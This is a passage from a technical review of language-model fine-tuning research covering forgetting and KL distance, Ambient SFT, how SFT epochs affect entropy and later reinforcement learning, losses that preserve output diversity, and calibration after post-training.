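Each correlation rests on only six trained models, so it would have to be beyond about ±0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none is. The table therefore doesn't show that more distance ever means less forgetting. But the relation was probably much weaker on the biomedical texts than in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models. If KL predicted forgetting as well here as it did there, the true correlation would be about 0.84, and six models would give a correlation of −0.5 or lower well under 1% of the time. The biomedical texts also did less damage (ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen's instruction-following score by 5.5 points, compared with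 14.9 for the news), which left less forgetting to predict.

Other results are mixed. *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT moved a small Qwen maths model furthest from its starting point and made it forget the most. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), KL was associated with forgetting when the model was trained by trying random changes to its weights, but not when it was trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

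Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, used the same Qwen model as Shenfeld and colleagues, also on science questions. Their reinforcement-learning model retained more of its old skills than their SFT model, despite a larger KL from the original model. They measured KL on the old tasks instead of the new one, and began reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so their result doesn't directly test the law. But it does show that a model can change its outputs more and still lose less. They suggest that retention depends on keeping the internal components behind old skills. About 68% of the attention heads they had identified as important in the original model remained important after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT.

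This casts doubt on using KL as a general gauge. A developer who compares similar runs on one task can probably learn something from it, but shouldn't expect one curve to cover every method and every kind of data. The doubt doesn't undermine the finding that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT on tasks with checkable answers, or the explanation of why it stays close to the starting model.

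### Choosing data that disturb the model less

If it matters what the model is trained toward, a developer can change the data and keep the number of steps the same. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens where the model assigns high probability to one word but the training example contains another. Fitting these unlikely words takes large changes to the weights. Leaving such tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the tests used. But some of these words may be what the developer wants to teach, such as a corrected fact.

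The same examples can also disrupt one model and be fairly harmless to another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on answers written by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT than in Qwen3-14B-Base. Qwen3-14B-Base presumably already wrote more like Qwen3-32B, which is from the same model family, but it differs from Gemma in other ways too.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) put an example answer in the prompt of a copy of the model, then train the original model, which doesn't see the example, to match the copy's predictions. The original model generates the training text, so it learns from other people's examples while staying on-policy, and the method needs no reward. It taught new tasks better than SFT and caused substantially less forgetting. However, *iSDFT* (2026) cites later work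 in which on-policy self-distillation increased forgetting and drift.

Data can also matter in ways that have little to do with distance. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained models on 3,981 moves from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The training instructions always called the moves up, down, left and right. When new instructions used numbers instead, success rose briefly during training and then fell to almost nothing. In a test that showed the new instructions but still accepted the old words, the models did about as well as ever, so they could still play but were ignoring the instructions.

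Replacing the names of the moves with random words in each training example largely fixed this collapse. Keeping the model close to its starting point also helped, but less, and it somewhat hurt performance on harder puzzles. Varying the instructions removed the cause of the collapse, whereas a shorter run would only have avoided some of it. Sokoban has a narrow set of right moves, so it isn't clear how far this result carries over to open conversation.

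### Penalising distance during fine-tuning

A more direct approach is to put the distance into the loss. An ordinary KL penalty does this, with uneven results against forgetting. Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient LLMs*, propose a looser version called Ambient SFT, which compares the two models only after flattening their predictions. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). For each token, the loss is

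L = −log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) + λ · KL(p_pre^(T) ‖ p_θ^(T))

The first term is ordinary SFT on model θ. The second is a penalty weighted by λ, where p_pre is a frozen copy of the pretrained model and the superscript marks flattened probabilities. As T goes to infinity, both models' predictions become uniform, so the penalty vanishes, leaving plain SFT. At T = 1, the penalty is ordinary knowledge distillation, which trains θ to match the pretrained model's probabilities.

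In the earlier example, reversing probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a penalty of 1.76 nats. At T = 2.5, the value used for most of the experiments, the same reversal gives a penalty of only 0.36 nats, so tuning can change the model's most likely word with a fairly small penalty. Flattening also narrows the gap between likely and unlikely words. A word with a probability of 0.001 is normally 900 times less likely than one with 0.9, but only about 15 times less likely at T = 2.5. The penalty therefore puts more weight on the pretrained model's ranking of rare words, about which a small dataset contains very little information.

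Daras and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on about 21,500 instruction examples for ten epochs. A quarter of the steps used only the penalty, and the rest used only the ordinary loss. The table gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. In the last column, T is higher for data sources that the base model predicts badly.

| Test | Base model | Plain SFT | Ambient SFT | Ambient SFT, T set by source |
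|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 56.2 | 77.1 | 71.7 | 78.6 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 48.5 | 38.7 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| Coding (HumanEval+) | 93.1 | 82.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 70.7 | 65.2 | 69.2 | 68.1 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 76.1 | 71.4 | 72.0 | 71.5 |

Plain SFT taught the model to follow instructions but made it worse at everything else in the table. Ambient SFT avoided most of that loss and improved the model's maths, though its gain in instruction following was smaller at first. Across four model sizes and eight tests, Ambient SFT beat plain SFT by an average of 8.0% to 20.3%.

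That average favors methods that barely change the model, because the untouched base models also beat plain SFT, by 5.7% to 9.1%. Most of the gain also appeared without the higher temperature. On the smallest model, the ordinary penalty at T = 1 gave a 17.0% improvement, compared with 20.3% at T = 2.5.

The temperature mattered more when the model needed to change more. When Daras and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model on long worked reasoning, Ambient SFT beat plain SFT by 3.5%. The ordinary penalty did 7.3% worse than plain SFT, and a penalty on changes to the weights did 37.1% worse, which left the model about as weak as before training. Staying close to the starting model is a poor goal in itself if that model lacks the behaviour a developer wants.

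### Fewer steps as a cheap limit on distance

An advocate of light fine-tuning can accept nearly all of this. Every run starts at zero distance from the original model, so if distance causes forgetting, stopping early is an easy way to limit both distance and forgetting. It needs no grader, no fresh samples and no second model in memory. Ambient SFT slows training by only about 10%, but reinforcement learning usually takes far more compute. Many qualities of a good assistant also have no simple test of correctness.

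The Ambient SFT results partly support this reply, because ten epochs is not light training. For Olmo 3 7B, Ambient SFT's average advantage over ten epochs of plain SFT was 15.4%. With ten times as many examples, Daras and colleagues stopped plain SFT after two epochs and Ambient SFT after four, and the advantage shrank to 3.4%, though the extra data may explain some of the drop. On the full dataset of 2.15 million examples, with two epochs for both methods, the advantage was 8.6%, so stopping early does not fully replace the penalty.

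Stopping early also gives up some of the skill the training was meant to teach. When Daras and colleagues extended plain SFT of Olmo 3 from two epochs to six on the middle-sized dataset, instruction following rose from 71.0 to 80.8, while maths fell from 37.3 to 30.0 and trivia from 63.7 to 59.2. With Ambient SFT, instruction following rose from 63.8 to 73.4 and the other scores stayed within about two points. Two epochs of plain SFT therefore taught nearly as much instruction following as six epochs of Ambient SFT, which makes light fine-tuning attractive to someone satisfied with that level. Someone who needs 80 has to accept more forgetting or find a better training target.

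In the example of answers A and B, taking fewer SFT steps on B moves the model less far, but in the same direction. Suppose training stops when the model is right 80% of the time, and A and the wrong answers have kept their old proportions to each other. The probabilities are now 0.16 for A, 0.64 for B and 0.2 for wrong answers, and the KL from new to old is 0.86 nats. This is much less than the 2.30 nats of a full run, but more than the 0.69 nats at which a model could have been right every time.

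However, a nearby solution is only useful if the starting model can already find it. Shenfeld and colleagues began all their language experiments with an assistant that sometimes gave right answers. If a base model gives a suitable reply once in 1,000 attempts, even the closest model that always gives one is 6.9 nats away, and nearly all the samples in reinforcement learning will be failures. A short round of SFT can make suitable replies common enough for on-policy training to work. Light SFT may therefore be a sensible first step before on-policy training, rather than an alternative to it, when turning a base model into an assistant.

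## Does output diversity fall as fine-tuning increases?

A model that trains longer on the same examples usually concentrates its probability on fewer next tokens. The examples and the task strongly affect how much variety its answers lose and whether the loss matters. Most studies compare finished models that differ in many ways, but one experiment changed only the number of epochs.

### More epochs on the same examples

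In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, on 5,000 coding problems with worked solutions from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They saved the model at five points between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs (roughly 300 to 1,800 weight updates) and ran the experiment with three random seeds. They then trained each saved model with the same 400 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded programs that passed every test.

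| Epochs of SFT | Entropy after SFT (nats) | Pass@1 after SFT | Pass@10 after SFT | Best pass@10 during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.481 |

Entropy fell by nearly half, though not steadily, while pass@1 rose. Developers often begin reinforcement learning from the checkpoint with the highest pass@1, which here was the worst one to start from. Aphale and Liu also cite a larger study by Kang and colleagues, covering hundreds of models, in which SFT beyond two epochs led to worse results from reinforcement learning.

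Before reinforcement learning, the extra epochs did little visible harm. Pass@10 rose slightly, and pass@64 stayed between 0.897 and 0.932, so the heavily trained models could still solve about as many problems when given enough attempts. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the point where the answer begins, so a model that had learned to open every answer in the same way would have low measured entropy even if the programs that followed were quite different.

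The size of the later harm depends on how it is measured. The last column of the table gives the best score reached at any point in training, on 40 problems with 20 attempts at each. In another evaluation, with 128 attempts per problem, pass@10 after reinforcement learning was 0.597 for the one-epoch model, 0.643 for 1.9 epochs and 0.553 for 5.8. Fine-tuning for much more than two epochs still hurt, but the gap between best and worst was 0.090 instead of 0.325, and the lightest fine-tuning was no longer the best. Reinforcement learning lowered pass@10 from all five starting points in this evaluation, by 0.017 to 0.148.

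### Why identical answers give reinforcement learning no signal

Aphale and Liu used a version of GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If three of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.375, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

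Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and a group holds g answers. The expected variance of the advantages, which measures how much there is to learn from, is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

If a share s of the group is right, the variance is s(1 − s), or s − s². The average of s is p, and the average of s² is p² + p(1 − p)/g, so the average variance is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/g), which is the same formula.

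With groups of eight, as in this experiment, the variance falls from 0.133 when p is 0.187 to 0.017 when p is 0.020. Over the same range, the chance that a whole group gets the same reward, (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸, rises from 19% to 85%. It passes 50% once p drops below 0.083.

Variety matters here because p is the chance of success on one particular problem. Of the two models used earlier to explain pass@k, the one with a 50% chance on each problem has a variance of 0.22 on both, while the one that always solves one problem and never the other has a variance of zero on both. Any model that always gives the same answer to a problem also has zero variance, however good it is on average.

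The Qwen model with 5.8 epochs of SFT had this problem during reinforcement learning. In one run, its pass@1 fell to 0.085 by step 50 and 0.020 by step 200. Aphale and Liu estimate that 85% of groups gave no signal at step 200. This estimate is rough because they calculated it from the average success rate on test problems, and the training problems may have been easier or harder.

The formula explains why a model in this state learns so slowly, but not how it got there. The 5.8-epoch model was initially right more often than the one-epoch model, so by the formula it had slightly more to learn from (0.133 against 0.112). Aphale and Liu attribute its decline to low entropy, which broadly fits the order of the results. However, identical answers would leave the model unchanged, so something must have actively pushed the success rate down.

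Aphale and Liu's attempted fixes also suggest that the explanation is incomplete. They applied label smoothing, which trains a model to keep a little probability on every token in its vocabulary, to the 5.8-epoch model. Its pass@1 before reinforcement learning rose to 0.600, where the variance is near its maximum, but its pass@10 during reinforcement learning never exceeded 0.214, the lowest in the study. So raising entropy doesn't help if the extra probability goes to tokens that make no sense. A small KL penalty during reinforcement learning didn't help either. They ran both tests with only one seed and one setting, so a better version of either might work.

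### When more training does no harm

The same recipe had no such effect on DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a larger programming model. Between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, its entropy fell from 0.399 to 0.185 nats, a slightly larger proportional drop than Qwen's. Its best pass@10 during reinforcement learning stayed between 0.861 and 0.891 at every fine-tuning depth, and reinforcement learning slightly improved every checkpoint. Evidently a model can lose half its entropy and still improve with further training. DeepSeek's pass@1 was at least 0.351 throughout, so by the formula no more than about 3% of its groups would have given no signal. But even after 5.8 epochs, it had more entropy than the Qwen model had after 1.9, so the comparison can't show whether its higher pass@1 or its higher entropy protected it.

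Too little SFT can also hold reinforcement learning back. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) invented thousands of biographies and asked a small Qwen model questions that combined facts from the prompt with facts recalled from training. For example, to give the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor, the model might have to read the editor's name in the prompt and recall the rest. SFT taught the model to recall facts and to read them from a prompt separately, and reinforcement learning then trained it on the combined questions.

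Cheng and colleagues began reinforcement learning from four points in the SFT run. After 1,000 steps of SFT, the model had not learned the separate skills well enough for reinforcement learning to achieve much. Starting from 2,000 steps worked much better, and results peaked at around 3,000. By 4,000 steps, the model had nearly memorised its training data, with an SFT loss of about 0.0004, and its average entropy had fallen from 0.129 to 0.071. Yet reinforcement learning still worked about as well as it had from 3,000 steps.

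The choice of examples mattered more than entropy. A model fine-tuned on some of the combined questions had almost the same entropy (0.072) but gained far less from the same reinforcement learning. Across three runs, models that had first learned the skills separately answered 48.8% of questions about unfamiliar kinds of relationship after reinforcement learning, compared with 31.5% for models trained on the combined questions from the start. These questions have a single right answer and a fairly fixed way to reach it, so memorising the SFT data may be less harmful here than in programming, where a problem has many good solutions.

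Entropy can also fall during SFT and still end up higher than the base model's. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B for three epochs on 46,000 maths problems with answers by DeepSeek-R1. Entropy dropped quickly during training, but the finished model's entropy was 0.31 nats, about twice the base model's 0.15. It had presumably risen at first, as the model picked up R1's long, discursive way of working. A base model trained on a great deal of mathematics can already have very low entropy, in which case staying close to it would preserve little variety.

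### Two teachers or several sources

A developer who doubles the amount of SFT usually adds new examples, which may be more or less varied than the old ones. Karouzos and colleagues could study this in Olmo 3 because its developers released the models from each stage of post-training. They compared the embedding-based diversity of the 7-billion-parameter models' outputs on 15 tasks.

Think, an assistant that reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct both start with SFT on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct then has a second round of SFT on 2.2 million more examples from a wider set of sources. Both models then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. A third group, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity,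 averaged over the tasks.

| Model | After SFT | Further change from DPO | Further change from reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | −7 | 93% |

Instruct came out of SFT considerably more varied than Think, even though it had been through Think's SFT and then a second round of similar size. The amount of SFT therefore doesn't determine output diversity by itself. Think was probably less varied because two teachers with similar habits give the model only a narrow range of answers to copy.

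The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Instruct's examples leave out the reasoning traces and add calls to outside functions. Its SFT also began from a model that had already lost much of its output diversity, so training on almost any different data might have restored some. A better test would train the base model separately on each dataset and vary the number of examples.

Broad SFT data also made little difference to the diversity of the final models. DPO removed 23 points of diversity from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had less before DPO, and the two models ended up within a few points of each other. A developer who chooses varied SFT data to preserve diversity therefore has to check how preference training changes it.

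The 93% for RL-Zero agrees with the evidence that on-policy training tends to stay near its starting point, but it is not a strong argument for skipping SFT, because a model that hardly changes can easily keep its variety. The RL-Zero models gained little, solving 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

Comparing models of equal accuracy is more informative. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped Think from writing out its reasoning, it scored about 49% on a set of algebra problems, the same as the RL-Zero model trained on maths. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's score by 15 points and Think's by 7. Think's answers were no more varied without the reasoning than with it, so the narrowing comes from what the model learned, not from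 writing out its reasoning first.

### Lost variety or fewer mistakes?

A base model's varied outputs include wrong answers, changes of subject and text that doesn't answer the question. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of the diversity lost in post-training comes from losing outputs like these, and that much of the rest now appears within each answer instead of across different answers. For example, an assistant explains both sides every time it answers a question to which the base model would say yes on one attempt and no on the next.

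In one study, Llama-2-7B and its chat version each gave five answers to 434 controversial questions and 50 open-ended ones, such as who was the greatest woman in history. The chat model's answers were more alike. On the open-ended questions, the vocabulary overlap between two answers was 0.34 for the chat model and 0.11 for the base model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chat model's answers were also much longer, averaging 552 words against 149. GPT-4 judged whether each chat answer covered everything in the base model's answers. Base answers that added something new were usually unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what the chat model had already said. On the controversial questions, most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model presented both sides much more often.

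Part of the narrowing appeared without any fine-tuning. Lake and colleagues gave the base model the URIAL prompt, which contains three example exchanges, and the overlap on open-ended questions rose from 0.11 to 0.24, more than half the way to the chat model's level. On the controversial questions, the prompt accounted for about a third of the rise. Some loss of variety therefore comes with behaving as an assistant, so even the lightest fine-tuning could not avoid it.

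The evidence that nothing useful disappears is weaker. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of each base answer as a whole, so a clumsy answer with one good idea would have counted as unhelpful, and the loss of that idea would not have shown up. Five samples per question are also too few to reveal a base model's rarer answers. Finally, one fuller answer can replace several different ones only for some kinds of request. This works well for a disputed question, but an assistant can't usefully combine five short stories into one.

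Karouzos and colleagues tested the same idea on tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity over all 16 answers and then over only the correct ones. If, for example, tuning lowered the first figure by 0.20 and the second by 0.12, 60% of the loss would be genuine narrowing and the other 40% would come from removing errors. By this method, genuine narrowing made up 83% of the loss on instruction following and 57% to 64% on maths. In programming, it made up 38% on MBPP and below 10% on HumanEval. The HumanEval figure may be too low, because Think's correct solutions were fairly uniform on a separate measure of program structure.

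A real loss of diversity may not matter much if the answers are good. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by about 24 points, to roughly 80%. It raised Think's by only 0.4 points, but a single answer from Think was already right 93% of the time. The harm is easier to see on HumanEval, where Think did better than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but worse with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%). Narrowing also does harm when a model's most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered every model's accuracy.

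This calculation can't be done for tasks without a right answer. A judge model preferred stories by Think and Instruct to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the effective number of different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for Think and Instruct. Think and Instruct are therefore better for someone who wants one story, but may not be for someone who wants 16 to choose from.

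On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested values, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Lake and colleagues' explanation might account for some of this loss, since 16 copies of a balanced answer would score zero on the embedding measure. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which points of view disappeared. They checked whether the answers contradicted one another, and found that Think's still did on the whole, whereas Instruct's no longer did. Think may have kept a real range of opinion, or it may be inconsistent.

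### Neglected patterns and forgotten ones

Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two reasons why SFT narrows a model. First, common patterns in the fine-tuning data dominate training, so the model can neglect rare ones. For example, it might hardly ever write a story told in letters, even if a tenth of the example stories are. Second, the model can forget patterns from pretraining that the fine-tuning data don't contain, such as ghost stories if none of the examples is one. A developer can treat the first problem by giving rare examples more weight, but reweighting can't restore patterns that are missing from the data.

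They compare losses aimed at each cause. Focal loss, which comes from computer vision, addresses neglect by multiplying the ordinary loss on each token by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives that token and γ is a positive constant. Tokens that the model predicts well then add very little to the loss, so unusual tokens have more influence on training.

GEM, short for game-theoretic entropy maximisation, deals with forgetting. Li and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that it amounts to ordinary SFT on a sharpened copy of the model's predictions. Each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/β), for a constant β between 0 and 1, and the loss on the correct token y is

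L = −β log p^(β)(y)

where p^(β) is the sharpened distribution. With β = 0.5, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. The loss treats the model as more certain than it really is, so training eases off early and the alternatives keep some probability. Suppose the data use one word 90% of the time and another 10%. Ordinary SFT aims for those proportions, while GEM with β = 0.5 aims for 75% and 25%. If training ran to the end, this would be the same as ordinary SFT followed by sampling at a temperature of 2. Real runs stop well before that, which is why GEM can lead to a different model.

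Klypa and Cherednichenko's loss, TOFU (for "tempered focal"), multiplies GEM's loss by the weight that focal loss would give the token. They calculate this weight from the model's unsharpened probabilities, because sharpening makes unlikely tokens even less likely and would give the hardest ones too much weight. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the correct token when the model chooses between two options, with β = 0.5 and γ = 2.

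| Loss | Push when the correct token has probability 0.2 | Push when it has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Focal loss | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| GEM | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| TOFU | 1.09 | 0.007 |

All three alternatives train slightly harder than ordinary SFT on unlikely tokens and much less on likely ones. In effect, they stop training early, token by token, much like light fine-tuning. Klypa and Cherednichenko take the success of focal loss and GEM as support for both proposed causes, but because the two losses act in nearly the same way, their success can't show that there are two separate problems. To separate the causes, one could count how often a tuned model produces the rare patterns in its fine-tuning data and how often it produces patterns found only in pretraining.

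### Gains and costs of the new losses

Klypa and Cherednichenko tested the losses mainly on the Alpaca dataset. The results for OLMo-2-13B, which had no earlier post-training, are typical. A lower Self-BLEU means more variety. A judge model scored quality from 0 to 5. The table also includes λ-PR, a loss from Verine and colleagues that trades quality for variety.

| Training | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality | Short instructions: Self-BLEU | Short instructions: quality |
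|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

TOFU's stories were as varied in wording as the base model's and much better written. On short instructions, TOFU recovered about three quarters of the variety that ordinary SFT had removed. In both cases, quality was 0.2 points lower than with ordinary SFT. TOFU also came out ahead on NoveltyBench, which counts answers that differ in meaning. The λ-PR results show that a model can be more varied than its base model but also worse.

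In mathematics, the loss in average accuracy was sometimes larger. Qwen-2.5-Math-7B trained with TOFU solved 88.0% of GSM8K problems at least once in several attempts, compared with 81.7% after ordinary SFT, but its average success rate per attempt fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. On MinervaMath, a harder set, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 30.9% to 38.6% and the average success rate hardly changed. TOFU therefore suits someone who can easily check many answers, as a programmer can by running tests, while ordinary SFT would be better for someone who reads only the first answer. On GSM8K, GEM had a higher average success rate than ordinary SFT in all three models tested, but solved fewer problems at least once.

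Klypa and Cherednichenko leave open whether the extra variety helps later reinforcement learning, and two tests of GEM gave conflicting results. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on 20,000 maths examples and then trained them with GRPO. GEM made Llama-3.2-3B's answers more varied than ordinary SFT did, but led to a lower average maths score after reinforcement learning (32.7 against 35.7). For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct the gap was small (55.5 against 56.0). Wang and colleagues started from the base version of the same Qwen model and found that GEM led to a higher score after reinforcement learning (56.2 against 53.7). They also used all 46,000 of their problems for reinforcement learning, while Chen and colleagues used about 2,000, so the extra variety may have had more chance to help.

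Both teams conclude that a model should spread its probability over several tokens only where more than one could be right. For example, a proof can start in several ways, but only one number correctly follows "7 × 8 =". Chen and colleagues add a term to the loss that draws the probability of the correct token towards one half, but only at positions where the model's top two or three tokens leave a fair amount of probability for others. After reinforcement learning, Llama scored 37.7 with this method and 35.1 when the term was applied at every position, which was slightly below ordinary SFT. The selection mattered less for Qwen, which scored 57.2 with it and 56.6 without.

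Wang and colleagues train the model towards a flattened copy of its own predictions, with more flattening where it is already unsure. This raised the score after reinforcement learning from 53.7 to 58.7. A plain bonus for entropy at every token raised entropy during SFT but slightly lowered accuracy. Light fine-tuning is similarly unselective, because stopping early cuts training short at every token, including tokens with a single right answer that the model has not yet learned.

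## Does calibration worsen as fine-tuning increases?

Fully post-trained assistants are usually much worse calibrated than their base models. Supervised fine-tuning alone often harms calibration less than full post-training. Training repeatedly on the same examples seems to make models overconfident, but there is little evidence that adding new examples does.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

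Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case because the answer is one token, so a model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that letter.

Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. Suppose a model gives one of two options a probability of 70% on many questions, but that option is right only 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut its average loss on these questions from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining rarely leaves such an easy improvement unused, but expect this to hold only where a small addition to the model could predict, from the question alone, how often the model will give each answer.

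To test longer answers, the researchers sampled 50 answers per question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were nearly all well calibrated on trivia and maths when they answered directly. When the models reasoned first, they became underconfident in maths, where the final answer is hard to predict before the reasoning is done.

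OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the effect of post-training on calibration widely known. Its charts showed that the pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was much worse after post-training. Few developers have published calibration results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked public reports for nine later model families, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none.

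### Base models and finished assistants

The current evidence therefore comes mostly from outside researchers testing open models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their developers' assistants on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. They ran each assistant with the plain prompt they gave the base model, and again with its chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. With the plain prompt, the assistants were on average 3.7 points more accurate than the base models, but their ECE was 13.1 points higher (0.193 against 0.062). The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. Without the template, it rose from 0.057 to 0.080 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.384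 for Gemma 3 4B.

The gaps are larger on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) found that ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.48 for Gemma 3 27B and from 0.06 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5 7B, while accuracy fell slightly. The Gemma assistant got 47.8% of the questions right, so its ECE would have been 0.52 if it had been completely certain of every answer. Its actual ECE was 0.48, so it was evidently close to certain nearly all the time.

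Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *The Alignment Paradox*, using 22,267 trivia questions without answer options. They counted the wrong answers that a model gave with at least 95% confidence. Llama 3.1 8B had 38 of them as a base model and 596 as an assistant, and across five pairs of models the number rose 10- to 35-fold. When they removed the chat template from three assistants, only 51%, 34% and 15% of the increase remained, which doesn't support their claim that most of it comes from the changed weights. The template may matter more here than on MMLU because it can change how an assistant words a free-form answer, and their measure of confidence averages over every token in the answer.

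These studies compare finished models, which had usually been through preference training or reinforcement learning as well as SFT. They therefore can't show how much of the damage to calibration came from SFT, or whether less SFT would have reduced it.

### SFT on its own

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, ran SFT on three base models using three instruction datasets. The table shows ECE on a 42-language version of MMLU for two of the datasets, OpenHermes and a mixture from the Tulu project. "Smoothed" refers to label smoothing, a fix discussed below.

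| Model | Base | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu | Tulu, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |

SFT raised ECE by 0.012 to 0.050 for Mistral and Llama, which is small compared with most of the gaps between base models and finished assistants. It made Gemma's calibration much worse. On a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro, SFT slightly improved Mistral's calibration, lowering ECE from 0.150 to about 0.13.

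Preference training may account for much of the rest. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base version of Mistral-7B, one with only SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. This is consistent with their theory, because SFT uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't. DPO can keep widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers even if the resulting probabilities don't match how often the model is right.

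SFT can also improve calibration. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an assistant already trained with reinforcement learning, on examples from seven tests. Some of the examples asked whether a given answer was correct. Average ECE on those tests fell from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO and further reinforcement learning on the same data made the model's confidence less reliable. Because the training examples came from the same tasks as the test questions, the model could learn how often it was right on them. Ordinary instruction data contain much less information about how often a model is right.

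### Ten epochs and up to 2,000 examples

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) varies the amount of SFT. The study covers six models of up to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned for translation, reading comprehension or maths. One experiment trained models for ten epochs and took a measurement after each. Another trained them on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples.

The study uses the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead of ECE. PRR measures how well confidence ranks the answers by quality. To calculate it, one discards answers in order, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. PRR is 1 if this works as well as discarding the worst answers first, and 0 if it works no better than discarding at random.

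The changes were erratic. PRR fell by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next, and the confidence measure that ranked answers best in the first few epochs was sometimes not the best later. The number of examples made a statistically significant difference in 31 of 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure. When every run had the same 2,500 updates, that number fell to 13, so some of the apparent effect of more examples probably came from more updates.

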